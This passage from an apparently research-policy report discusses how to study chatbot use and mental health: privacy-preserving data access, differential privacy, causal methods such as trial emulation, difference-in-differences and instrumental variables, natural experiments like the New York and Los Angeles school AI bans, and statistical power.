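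The ABCD Study already knew about the misleading reports but chose not to tell participants because it did not want to draw more attention to them. *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* acknowledges that some families were dismayed. That could discourage them from returning, and the study depends on seeing the same people every year. A study that asks for participants' chats will need even more trust, so it would be wiser to promise at the start that it will be the first to tell them about any misuse.

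The ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth* concedes that technical safeguards on access can't prevent misuse in analysis and interpretation. Chat data would have the same problem, since someone who wanted to portray members of some religion as mentally unstable could do it with anonymous totals. Committees that review projects before granting access can prevent some of this misuse if applicants are honest about their plans.

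### Four ways to use the data

| Method | What it protects | What it leaves exposed or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to linkage: participants let the company release their records to a study | The user's right to choose | Other people mentioned in the chats; the study loses everyone who refuses |
| Secure facility: researchers work on the data inside a controlled system and take out only checked results | Against copying and leaks | Approved researchers may still read private material |
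| Automated summaries: software labels the chats and no person reads them | Against curious eyes | Wrong labels are hard to spot, and nobody can relabel chats that have been deleted |
| Differential privacy: software adds random noise to published figures | Against working out one person's data from the results | Detail about small groups |

These methods work best together because each covers a different stage. Suppose researchers want to use a panel of 5,000 people to study whether heavy chatbot use precedes loneliness. Participants consent and give their account details to an independent body, which passes the details to the company. The company runs agreed software over those accounts and returns daily counts, such as minutes of use and number of conversations about relationships, without any conversation text. The independent body joins the counts to the survey answers inside a secure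 facility, where the researchers analyze the data. Before any results leave the facility, staff check that no table describes only a handful of people.

This arrangement keeps the survey answers from the company and the chats from the researchers. Braghieri and colleagues used a similar one, in which the college health association matched Facebook's arrival dates to its own survey. The company would still learn which of its users were in the panel and could have a reason to treat them better than others, so the researchers should compare panel members' counts with those for ordinary users.

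The European regulation sensibly requires the operator of the secure facility to give each researcher an individual login, record who accessed what, and provide enough computing power for the project. The last requirement matters because a company could otherwise grant access and still defeat a study by giving it a slow machine.

Some facilities also withhold results for small groups. In OpenAI's usage study, Chatterji and colleagues compared people's occupations with their messages through a vendor's "clean room", which let them run calculations without seeing any individual's record. Six of the authors, then the vendor, had to approve each query, and the vendor released no figures for groups of fewer than 100 users. The vendor deleted the occupation data when the study ended, so nobody can follow those users' later careers.

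Even with a minimum group size, comparing two tables can expose one person. Suppose a table shows that 4 of a company's 120 night-shift nurses discussed suicide with a chatbot. One nurse resigns, and the next table shows 3 of 119. Both groups are above 100, but anyone who knows who resigned can infer that she was one of the four.

### What noise does to small groups

Differential privacy closes that loophole. The idea is that a published result should be almost as likely whether or not any one person's data went into it. Stated exactly, for every possible result:

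*probability with her data ≤ e^ε × probability without her data*

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strict "almost" is. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including the nurse's data can make any given result at most 65% more likely. A smaller ε protects her better.

The usual method for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The size of the noise depends on how far one person could move the figure:

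*SD of the noise = 1.41 × largest change one person can make ÷ ε*

One person changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 ÷ 0.5, or about 2.8. About 95% of the time, the published count will be within 6 of the true one. A count of 10,000 users might be published as 9,996 or 10,005, an error too small to matter, but a count of 10 could easily be published as 5 or 15. The nurses' tables might show 6 and 2, or 1 and 5, which would reveal almost nothing about the woman who left.

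The noise matters little for a single count. The number of people in crisis already varies by chance from week to week, with an SD of roughly the square root of the average, so in any group averaging more than about eight cases, this variation is larger than the noise.

Baselines require publishing the same figure repeatedly, though, and the privacy losses add up. If a company published a weekly count for a year at ε = 0.5 each time, a person who appeared in every count would have a total ε of 26, which is hardly any protection. To keep the year's total at 0.5, each week's ε would have to be about 0.01, and the SD of the noise would rise to about 147. That much noise would matter little in a national count of 15,000 but would make a count of 150 in one city useless. More refined privacy accounting reduces the noise, but the trade-off remains, so a company should regularly publish a few chosen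 figures rather than everything it can count.

Heavy users are the hardest to measure privately, because one of them can change a total so much. In the phone records of American children, the children averaged 0.76 minutes of AI use a day, while the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours. For 1,000 such children, the total would be 760 minutes a day. To protect a child who might account for 180 of those minutes, the noise added to the total would need a standard deviation of about 510 minutes, two-thirds of the total itself. An analyst could count at most 10 minutes per child, which would cut the standard deviation to 28 minutes. But then a child who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day would count the same as one who uses it for ten minutes, and the total would hide the heavy use the study was meant to find.

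Public statistics with noise added to protect privacy work well for tracking whole populations but poorly for studying the small number of people at greatest risk. To study those people, researchers need to analyze individual records in a secure facility, with each person's consent. An ordinary panel will include few heavy users, so the company would have to invite a random sample of them to join.

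### What companies could keep now

All of these methods assume that the data still exist. Under the European regulation, a company can answer a request by showing that it doesn't hold what the researchers want. Years may pass before regulators and courts settle who gets access to what, and by then the records from 2026 may be gone. A useful minimum would be:

- a dated log of every change to the model, its standing instructions and its main features, with the countries and groups that received each change first
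- the results of A/B tests that measured how long or how often people used the product, with the size of each group
- for a random sample of a million accounts, the date of first use, an age band, and daily minutes of use by broad purpose and model version
- monthly totals of conversations flagged for possible crisis or dependence
- every version of the software that does the flagging, with its known error rates and the results of running old and new versions on the same conversations
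- fuller records, including text, for people who have joined a study and agreed to this

The first two items contain nothing about any individual, and there seems to be no good reason not to keep them. Companies worried that a log of model changes would help competitors could deposit it with an archive that would open it after five years. The sampled accounts would take up very little storage. They should include under-18s, because the published OpenAI sample left them out and they are the group parents and lawmakers most want evidence about.

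The case against keeping data is strongest for individual records. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and possible future research is a weak reason to keep it, even with the law's exceptions for research. Hackers can steal stored data, and courts can demand it. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge in 2025 ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, and later to give the newspaper's lawyers access to 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

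Keeping records could also change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Someone who knows a company will store a note of their suicidal thoughts for ten years may stop mentioning them, to the chatbot or to anyone. A list of accounts flagged for possible psychosis would also be valuable to insurers, employers and the police, although by OpenAI's own account some of the flags would be wrong.

For these reasons the list above includes crisis flags only as monthly totals, except for people who have consented. Researchers could use the totals to see whether flags became more common after a new model came out, but not whether the people flagged in 2026 had recovered by 2028. They can learn that only if enough of those people join a study.

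## Separating AI's effect from other causes

Two studies of AI use and depression, published by the same research team within four months of each other in 2026, seem to disagree. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people once, in April and May 2025, and found that people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used it. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) followed people over several months and found that frequent users did no worse than anyone else.

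The first study adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and whether people lived in a city. The gap of 1.08 points (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62) is about 0.16 standard deviations. The gap was slightly smaller, 0.86 points, for people who used AI several times a day. It would be expected to be larger if more use did more harm, but the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not. The study had no record of earlier psychiatric diagnoses, and according to the paper, the results fit equally well with depression leading people to use AI.

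The second study used three waves of surveys between June 2024 and January 2025. People who used AI several times a week or more ended up 0.18 points lower on the PHQ-9 than people who used it less, with an interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher.

### Imitating a trial with survey data

The second study's method is called target trial emulation. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* credits Hernán and Robins with setting it out in two steps. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could. They then copy each part of it as closely as their data allow. For AI use and depression, the result might look like this:

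| Part of the protocol | Imagined trial | Copy, using a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Adults who have not used a chatbot for a year | Panel members who reported no use in the past year |
| What researchers compare | Starting daily use, or not starting | The same, from people's reports |
| Assignment | A coin toss | People choose, and researchers adjust for how the groups differed beforehand |
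| Start of follow-up | The day of the toss | The wave in which a person starts, or could have started |
| Outcome | PHQ-9 a year later | PHQ-9 a year later |
| Analysis | Everyone told to start against everyone told not to, even if they later switched | Everyone who started against everyone who did not, even if they later switched |

The adjustment often works by weighting. Suppose a panel has 200 depressed members and 800 others, and that 30% of the depressed members and 10% of the others start using AI. The starters are then 60 depressed people and 80 others, so they would look unhappier than the non-starters even if AI had no effect. Researchers can weight each starter by 1 divided by the chance that someone like them would start. The 60 then count as 200 and the 80 as 800, which restores the panel's original mix. Researchers weight the non-starters in the same way, using the chance of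 not starting. Weighting can correct only for differences the panel measured before people started using AI, so it would miss a divorce nobody asked about.

*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the bias that strict rules about who can join a study and when follow-up begins help prevent. An early study compared women already taking hormone therapy with women who were not, and found less heart disease among the users. A later randomised trial found more heart disease among users, as did other researchers when they reanalysed the early study's data by comparing women who started the therapy with women who didn't. Women harmed by the therapy early on were less likely to be in the original group of users, so that group looked healthier than it should have.

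Researchers studying chatbots could easily make the same mistake. Someone who felt worse after two months with a companion chatbot and deleted it would count as a non-user in a survey a year later, which would make users look better and non-users look worse. Researchers would also be wrong to compare people who kept using a chatbot all year with everyone else, because nobody knows at the start of the year who will keep using it. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 studies of drug treatments, more than three-quarters of which had at least one avoidable bias of this general kind. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* describes a reporting checklist, published in 2025, on which researchers state each part of the imagined trial and how they copied it, which should make such errors easier to spot.

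### How much the second study settles

Perlis and colleagues began following people more than 18 months after ChatGPT's release and grouped them by how often they used AI at that point. Many of the frequent users had probably been using it for months, so the study would have missed any harm that came early and then levelled off.

Only 3,109 (16%) of the 19,099 people surveyed at the start answered the follow-up survey. If frequent AI users who became depressed were especially likely to ignore the follow-up invitation, the remaining frequent users would look healthier than frequent users as a whole. Researchers can reweight the sample for differences they measured at the start, but not for depression that began afterwards.

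The two papers also define heavy use differently. The first compares daily users with people who never use AI, while the second compares people who use it at least several times a week with everyone who uses it less. In the first study's sample, 3,984 people used AI at least several times a week, and 2,152 of them (54%) used it daily. If only the daily users had the extra point or so of depression, the wider group would average about half a point extra. That is within the second study's interval, so the two results may not conflict.

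HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers as concluding that confounding may explain earlier findings and that any effect on the whole population is probably modest, though they can't rule out large effects in a very small group. This seems right, though incomplete. The second study is better evidence on cause and effect than the first. It makes an average harm of a full point in a few months unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a harm of half a point or a benefit of nearly a full point.

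### When low mood comes first

Reverse causation is a serious possibility with chatbots, since many companies advertise them as company for lonely people. With two waves of data, researchers can test both directions at once using what they call a cross-lagged model:

*later depression = a × earlier depression + b × earlier AI use + error*

*later AI use = c × earlier AI use + d × earlier depression + error*

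If b is above zero, people who used more AI became more depressed than their earlier scores would predict. If d is above zero, which can be true at the same time, people who were more depressed went on to use more AI.

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, fitted such a model to data from 3,843 Chinese adolescents surveyed in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. Anxiety and depression in spring predicted greater dependence on AI in autumn, but dependence in spring did not predict later anxiety or depression. Wanting to escape from problems and wanting social contact explained part of the first link, while wanting entertainment did not. About 1,200 pupils dropped out between the two surveys, and they differed slightly from the others in anxiety, depression and dependence in spring.

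The study supports reverse causation, but mostly for an older kind of product. Both waves of data were collected before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so for these pupils AI meant things like the voice assistants on their phones. The data is therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots, but it is an unusually good baseline for studying them if the team can still reach these pupils, because it includes scores for both mental health and dependence on AI. The share who met the study's definition of dependence rose from 17% to 24% between the two waves, so researchers who began a study in 2023 could have blamed ChatGPT for a rise that was already under way.

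*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice tended to be lonelier, and that loneliness was linked to lower well-being. Changes over the six months did not show the same pattern. This weakens the case that such use makes people lonely, though it doesn't show that loneliness led people to use ChatGPT either. The paper suggests that the effects may be short-lived. If a lonely evening leads to a long chat and the chat to a bad night's sleep, the whole sequence is over in hours. Surveys six months apart can't reveal the direction of such effects, but short daily questions on a phone could.

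The Japanese study did find that well-being declined over the six months among people who used ChatGPT for programming. It covered seven kinds of use, so one such result could be due to chance. But *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students published in October 2026, also linked using AI for programming to more depressive symptoms, along with using it for help with writing. It linked looking up information to fewer symptoms, and found no link between symptoms and how often students used AI overall. All of these associations were small. Workload is an obvious confounder, because a student who relies on AI to finish an essay may be unhappy about the deadline.

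Adjusting for every available confounder can remove part of AI's effect, because AI use may have already changed some of them. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study from 2026, adjusted for depression at every wave. If support from a chatbot makes students less depressed, and being less depressed makes them less lonely, that adjustment hides some of the benefit. The paper rightly describes its results as associations after removing general distress, not overall associations. A depression score from 2021 is much safer to adjust for, because ChatGPT can't have influenced it.

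### Age, calendar year and birth year

Even perfect records of AI use would leave a problem with long-term trends. A girl born in 2010 turned 12 in the year ChatGPT came out and turns 16 in 2026. If she is more depressed at 16, she may just be older, since depression usually becomes more common during the teenage years. Researchers could instead compare her with girls who were 16 in 2022. But those girls were born in 2006, so they were 14 when schools closed for the pandemic, whereas she was 10. The three quantities are tied together:

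*age = calendar year − birth year*

Suppose depression scores in a panel of people of all ages rise by 0.2 points a year. One explanation is that each year of age adds 0.2 points and nothing else matters. Another is that age has no effect, each calendar year adds 0.2 points for everybody, and each later year of birth subtracts 0.2 points. Because age equals calendar year minus birth year, the two explanations predict exactly the same score for every person in every year. Researchers can't distinguish them by collecting more data, so they have to add an assumption, for example that average mood doesn't change with age between 30 and 45.

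This problem affects only steady trends. If people of every age became more depressed in the same month, ageing couldn't be the reason. But AI use spread over several years, so any effect on a population would probably look like a steady trend. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing people of the same age in the same year who differ in their exposure to AI, ideally for reasons unrelated to their mood.

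The pandemic distorts any baseline taken in 2022, which would otherwise be the natural starting point as the last year before ChatGPT. Suppose 10% of teenagers were lonely in 2019, 16% in 2022 and 16% in 2026. A survey that began in 2022 would show no change. But if loneliness would have fallen to 12% as the pandemic receded, something else has added 4 percentage points. If loneliness had in fact fallen to 12%, researchers might have credited chatbots with a recovery from the pandemic. The pace of recovery also varied by place. Los Angeles kept its schools closed for about a year, so its pupils may have had more to recover from than pupils elsewhere. Researchers need survey waves from before 2020 to see what was normal.

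### What the school bans could reveal

Difference-in-differences, the method behind the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges, suits this kind of problem because it subtracts whatever affects everyone.

Suppose one school district bans AI in September 2026, a similar district doesn't, and both give pupils the same supervised maths test every spring.

| Average score | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
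|---|---|---|---|---|
| District with a ban | 50 | 49 | 48 | 49 |
| District without one | 54 | 53 | 52 | 51 |

Scores rose by 1 point in the district with the ban and fell by 1 in the other, so the estimated effect is 1 − (−1), or 2 points. The assumption of parallel trends is believable here because both districts had been losing a point a year in the earlier years. If the district with the ban had instead scored 46, 47 and 48 before reaching 49, the method would still give 2 points, but the district would already have been gaining 2 points a year on its neighbour, so none of the 2 points would be due to the ban. A researcher whose data began in spring 2026 couldn't tell these two cases apart.

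Two real bans began that autumn. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports that New York City planned a one-year pause on student use of AI through eighth grade. The pause covers about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils, with exceptions for technology that helps disabled pupils and those learning English. *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (Chalkbeat, 2026) adds that high schools may still make limited use of AI and that officials were disabling AI features in 38 programs. In Los Angeles, software now blocks all generative AI tools on pupils' school laptops and tablets, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). The announcement surprised parents and even the school board, which is useful for research because families had little chance to change their behaviour in advance.

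The most obvious comparison, between New York's eighth and ninth graders, can't fully isolate AI's effect. The two grades are in the same city and fall on either side of the cutoff, but the city restricted screens at the same time. Gould reports that most children up to second grade are not allowed to use individual devices in class, and that pupils in grades three to eight have time limits on laptops. If eighth graders start to concentrate better than ninth graders, less screen time could be the reason.

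*LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) contrasts the Los Angeles moratorium with a New York ban that stops at middle school, so researchers could compare changes among high school pupils in the two cities. But Los Angeles had other limits on classroom technology, and it restricted phones in school in February 2025, while New York did so that September. Each comparison of this kind has its own flaw, so agreement among several would be more convincing than any one of them. Researchers should also run the same calculation on dozens of districts without an AI ban. If a fifth of them show a difference as large as the one in Los Angeles, the Los Angeles result is weak evidence that the moratorium had an effect.

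These bans cover school devices and lessons, but most older pupils have a phone and could still use AI on it. If a ban changes AI use for one pupil in five, and those pupils' maths scores rise by 5 points, the district average rises by 1. To estimate the 5-point effect from the district average, researchers must know how much pupils' use fell. Chalkbeat reports that New York officials admit they have little hard data on how much AI their schools were using. The city already surveys pupils from sixth grade up every year, so it could add a question about AI use in spring 2027. That would be too late to measure use before the ban, but in time for a baseline before the pause ends.

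*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York had blocked it the next month, followed by Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland. New York and Los Angeles were both softening their position by the summer of 2023. Those bans probably changed too little to study, because few pupils relied on ChatGPT yet, but they do show that districts restricting AI aren't a random sample. A district that has twice moved quickly against AI may also be quick to hire counsellors or change its maths curriculum.

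### When individuals choose their own start date

Parallel trends are harder to believe when people choose when to start using AI. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika", a companion chatbot, and compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The study matched them with users with similar histories who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither. After their first Replika post, people expressed more grief and focused more on relationships, but they also used more language suggesting loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

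Replika may have contributed to that, but so may whatever led people to use it. In one post that Yuan and colleagues paraphrase, the writer is losing friends, feels lonely and wonders whether Replika could help. That person's loneliness might well have kept rising without a chatbot. Matching people on their earlier posts helps if those posts already show friends drifting away, but not if the trouble started the week before the first post about Replika. The first post is also a poor record of first use, because someone might talk to Replika for months before joining a forum about it.

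A school ban avoids this problem because districts don't ban AI in response to how one pupil is feeling. Other interruptions that users don't choose also avoid it.

### Outages, national bans and withdrawn products

The first national interruption was in Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from the end of March 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools that bypass such blocks. At least for programmers, the interruption may have effectively lasted only two days. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire covers the past two weeks, so it would have been nearly useless for measuring the effect.

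Outages are shorter still, usually lasting hours. They suit outcomes that researchers can count by the hour, such as calls to crisis lines, messages to friends or time spent on homework problems. When ChatGPT fails at three in the morning in California, most Californians are asleep and wouldn't have used it, so researchers can compare them with people in Paris, where it is noon.

Withdrawn products may matter more for mental health because people can be attached to them. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic role play, and many users wrote online as though a partner had died or changed personality. These posts are good evidence that some users were attached. But losing a companion may hurt even if having one helped, so the posts don't show that these users would have been happier had they never started.

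In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters. The restriction could be more informative because it affected 17-year-old users but not 18-year-olds. Plenty of other things change at 18, but they did in 2024 too, so researchers can subtract the 2024 gap between the two ages from the gap after the restriction. Some teenagers lie about their age and others will have moved to rival services, so it would be important to ask teenagers what they did instead. Researchers could still attempt this with any panel that recorded which chatbots teenagers used before that November.

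### Predicting who would adopt from what they did in 2021

If no company or government interrupts AI use, researchers can look for something else that made certain people more likely to adopt it. In the most ambitious attempt so far, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. The records come from Comscore, a company that gives households free software and other incentives to let it track their browsing. The study's main analysis covers 42,886 households, and it proceeds as follows:

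1. A language model listed the five main things people do on each of about 160,000 websites and judged which of them ChatGPT could do or help with. Wikipedia scored 5 out of 5, and Facebook and Netflix scored 0.
2. The researchers calculated what share of each household's browsing time in 2021 went to sites that scored 4 or 5. They call this the household's exposure to AI, although nobody could use ChatGPT yet.
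3. They checked whether it predicted adoption. By the end of 2024, 20% of the most exposed third of households had used ChatGPT on their home computer, compared with 12% of the least exposed third.
4. They compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in more and less exposed households of similar age and income in the same area.

Exposure in 2021 serves here as an instrumental variable, which is a variable that makes people more likely to adopt something, in this case ChatGPT, and affects the outcome only through that adoption. A household that loses a job may start using ChatGPT and change its browsing in the same month, which would bias a direct comparison of users with non-users. A job loss in 2023 can't have affected the household's habits in 2021.

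The calculation is a division. A one-unit increase in exposure, on a logarithmic scale, raised the share of households that had used ChatGPT by 1.9 percentage points and raised leisure browsing by about 2.9%. If exposure influenced leisure only through ChatGPT, then those extra 1.9 households in every 100 must account for the whole rise:

*effect of ChatGPT on leisure browsing = 0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5*

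The result is also on a log scale, so 1.5 means that households that adopted ChatGPT multiplied their leisure browsing by about 4.5. The share of browsing time they spent on leisure rose by about 31 percentage points. Time on productive sites, such as those for education, shopping or job hunting, did not detectably change.

The estimated rise to four and a half times as much leisure browsing is hard to believe and very imprecise. The published statistics imply a 95% interval from about 1.1 times to 18 times, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. For productive browsing, the interval runs from a fall of roughly two-thirds to nearly a tripling, which is too wide to conclude that it was unchanged.

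The causal conclusion depends on the assumption that households' 2021 habits affected later leisure only through ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues offer some support for this assumption. More and less exposed households did not diverge during 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the rise in leisure came mainly in 2024, when adoption grew fastest. They also adjusted for the broad types of site households visited, so they weren't simply comparing families who read with families who watch films.

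Other causes could also have contributed. The sites that scored highest include homework services such as Quizlet and MathXL. A teenager who did schoolwork on the family computer in 2021 might have left school by 2024 and be using it for games. Adjusting for time on education sites removes some of this problem, but not the part that comes from which education sites a family used. Google also began placing AI summaries above American search results in May 2024, which would have saved time for exactly the households that looked up a lot of facts, whether or not they ever used ChatGPT. And because the calculation divides by such a small number, small errors change the estimate a lot. If something else caused a third of the 2.9% rise, the estimate would drop from 4.5 times to about 2.7. The estimate depends heavily on an assumption that was tested against only one year of earlier data, from a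 year still affected by the pandemic.

Blank and colleagues attribute the extra leisure to time saved. In the half-hour windows around ChatGPT use, 80% of browsing was on productive sites, which suggests that people weren't using it mainly for fun. Time on search and news sites fell as a share of the total, and time on games rose. The researchers use a model of how households divide their time to infer that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient, and they conclude that adopters are better off. But the records don't measure how anyone felt. Four more hours of gaming might mean that someone is getting needed rest or that they have stopped seeing their friends. The data also leave out phones, so some of the change may come from people moving tasks between devices.

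The method would still be valuable for psychological research. Researchers with 2021 panel data on what people did online could predict who would take up AI, then compare changes in PHQ-9 scores between people more and less likely to do so. The panel would need to be very large because exposure only weakly predicts adoption. A household one standard deviation above average in exposure was only about 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT.

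### What randomised trials can and can't add

Randomized trials avoid most of these difficulties because they assign participants to conditions by chance. In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI collected more than 300,000 messages from 981 participants, or about 11 per person per day. They found no average difference between the chatbot versions they tested. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial could not compare chatbot use with none.

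*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* gave Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. Those given Therabot received daily prompts to use it for four weeks and could keep using it for another four. Their symptoms improved more than those of people on the waiting list. The comparison ended after eight weeks, when the people on the waiting list also got access. The trial tested only a purpose-built product on people who had sought help, and people on a waiting list may do worse than people who aren't expecting treatment.

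In a trial published in April 2026, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, average PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points among people who used an AI therapy app and by 2.5 among people who used ChatGPT, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 2.5-point drop does not measure ChatGPT's effect, because people tend to join such trials when they feel unusually low, and many would have felt better a few weeks later anyway.

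Eight weeks is long for a trial in this field, but the effects that worry people most could take years to appear. If relying on a chatbot slowly erodes someone's ability to make decisions alone, a trial would have to keep a comparison group away from chatbots for years to detect it. Few people would agree to that, and even fewer would comply, because their search engines, phones and employers all supply AI.

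Trials that assign individuals also miss spillover onto the comparison group, and they are even less able to detect changes in norms. Once most applicants polish their letters with AI, a plain letter may look careless and put its writer at a disadvantage that didn't exist in 2021. A trial run today can show what happens when one student gives up AI while her classmates keep it, but not what her school would be like if none of them had it.

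### Assigning whole schools and regions

To measure those effects, researchers can assign groups instead of individuals. Suppose 90 schools join a study of an AI tutor. In 30 schools nobody gets it, in 30 a lottery gives it to half the pupils, and in 30 everyone gets it. After a year the researchers ask how many times a week pupils turn to a classmate for help.

| School | Pupils with the tutor | Pupils without it |
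|---|---|---|
| Nobody has it | – | 6 |
| Half have it | 3 | 5 |
| Everyone has it | 2 | – |

An ordinary trial inside the middle group of schools would compare pupils who have the tutor, at 3, with pupils who don't, at 5, and find a drop of 2. But the figure for pupils without the tutor has also fallen, from 6 in schools with no AI to 5, perhaps because their classmates are out of the habit of working together. In schools where everybody has the tutor the figure is 2, so the full drop is 4, twice what the ordinary trial would suggest. Whether that is bad depends on what pupils do with the time, so the study should also measure learning and friendship.

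New York could do something similar when its one-year pause ends. If it decides to bring AI back, it could let schools resume in a random order over two years and use those still waiting as the comparison group. Random ordering would avoid the usual problem with comparing early and late adopters, which is that schools with keener head teachers tend to start sooner. The city would need to survey pupils before the first schools resumed, and it would learn only about AI in school, since pupils in every group could still use a chatbot at home.

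Companies could do the same with regions, since they already release features in some places before others. In April 2025 OpenAI gave paying users a version of ChatGPT that could draw on all their past conversations, but at first withheld it from the European Union and Britain. A panel with members in the United States and Europe could have compared changes in attachment to ChatGPT during the delay. But Americans and Europeans differ in many ways, so randomizing the launch order among similar regions would give much better evidence. Even then, norms spread between regions online, and a study with ten regions has only ten units to compare, however many people live in them.

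Staggered launches can also provide some evidence about slow effects even after every region has the product. If one region got it in 2027 and another in 2029, then in 2032 researchers can compare five years of exposure with three, although they no longer have an unexposed region for comparison.

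## How small an effect could be seen, and when to raise the alarm

Any comparison between regions, schools or survey years can miss a real effect if too few people take part. Researchers can calculate in advance the smallest effect a study would probably detect. A survey of 10,000 people per wave could probably detect a change of 0.05 standard deviations in the national average, but it would almost certainly miss a doubling of severe crises among a small group of chatbot users.

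### Two surveys of different people

Suppose a survey office gives the PHQ-9 to *n* people in 2026 and to *n* other people in 2030. Each sample's average differs from the true average by chance, and the typical size of that difference, the standard error, is 1 SD divided by √n. The change between the two averages includes both errors, so its standard error is √(1/n + 1/n), or √(2/n), SD.

A difference counts as statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, the survey would find it only half the time, because chance lowers an estimate as often as it raises it. For an 80% chance of success, the true effect must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, which makes 2.8 in total:

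*minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/n) × √(design effect)*

J-PAL, a network of economists who run trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives a general version for groups of unequal size. Jakiela's *Power Calculations* uses the same multiplier of 2.8.

The design effect measures the precision lost because real surveys aren't simple random samples. Interviewers visit several households in one neighbourhood to save travel, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. If they interview 10 people in each neighbourhood, and neighbours' scores have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. Weighting the answers to match the population usually increases it further. At a design effect of 1.5, 10,000 interviews are as precise as about 6,700 from a simple random sample.

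With 10,000 people per wave, the smallest detectable change is about 0.05 standard deviations (2.8 × √1.5 × √(2/10,000) ≈ 0.049). If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, that is a quarter of a point.

The 0.049 SD is a change in the average for everyone. If 30% of people use AI and only they are affected, the effect on users must be 0.049 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.16 SD, to produce that change. That is as large as the gap in depression that Perlis and colleagues found between daily users and people who never used AI.

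| People per wave | Smallest detectable change in the average | Effect on users needed to produce it, if 30% use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 SD | 0.51 SD |
| 10,000 | 0.05 SD | 0.16 SD |
| 40,000 | 0.02 SD | 0.08 SD |
| 100,000 | 0.015 SD | 0.05 SD |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A change that a survey detects could still have a cause other than AI.

Small surveys can also produce significant results that greatly exaggerate a change or get its direction wrong, which Gelman and Carlin (2014) call errors of magnitude and sign. Suppose the true change is 0.02 SD and each wave has 1,000 people. The standard error is then about 0.055 SD, so only estimates of at least 0.107 SD in either direction are significant. Any significant estimate in the right direction is therefore more than five times the true change. About 15% of the significant estimates would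 show an improvement where there was harm, or the reverse. If journals and newspapers report only the significant results, readers will see a series of large effects that contradict each other. Gelman and Carlin advise researchers to base these calculations on realistic estimates from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated.

### Following the same people

A panel can detect smaller changes because each person serves as their own comparison. Somebody who is gloomier than average in 2026 will probably still be gloomier than average in 2027, and that lasting difference cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. If *r* is the correlation between people's scores in the two waves, the formula becomes:

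*minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2(1 − r)/n) × √(design effect)*

With 10,000 people, a correlation of 0.6 and the same design effect, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.03 SD. If AI affects only the 30% who use it, the average effect on them must be about 0.10 SD to be detected in the whole sample.

Researchers can also use a panel to compare members who take up AI with members who don't. If 3,000 start and 7,000 don't, they could detect a difference of about 0.07 SD between the two groups' changes. This comparison is more sensitive to effects on users, but it misses any spillover that both groups share. Researchers also need to know who started, and errors in people's reports of their own use would shrink the apparent effect.

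Attrition removes much of the panel's advantage. If 15% of the remaining members leave each year, about 4,400 of the 10,000 are left after five years, and the smallest detectable change rises from 0.03 to 0.046 SD. The correlation between the first and last scores (r) will probably have fallen too. If r has fallen to 0.4, the smallest detectable change is 0.056 SD, and two fresh samples of 10,000 could have detected a smaller one. A panel can detect smaller changes than fresh samples of its original size only while the share of members who remain is larger than 1 − r.

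Dropout can also bias the result. Suppose 15% of members leave within a year, and their depression scores rose by 0.3 SD more than those of the remaining members just before they left. The average rise among those who stay would then be 0.15 × 0.3, or 0.045 SD, lower than the true rise. This bias is larger than the smallest change the panel could detect, and recruiting more people would not reduce it.

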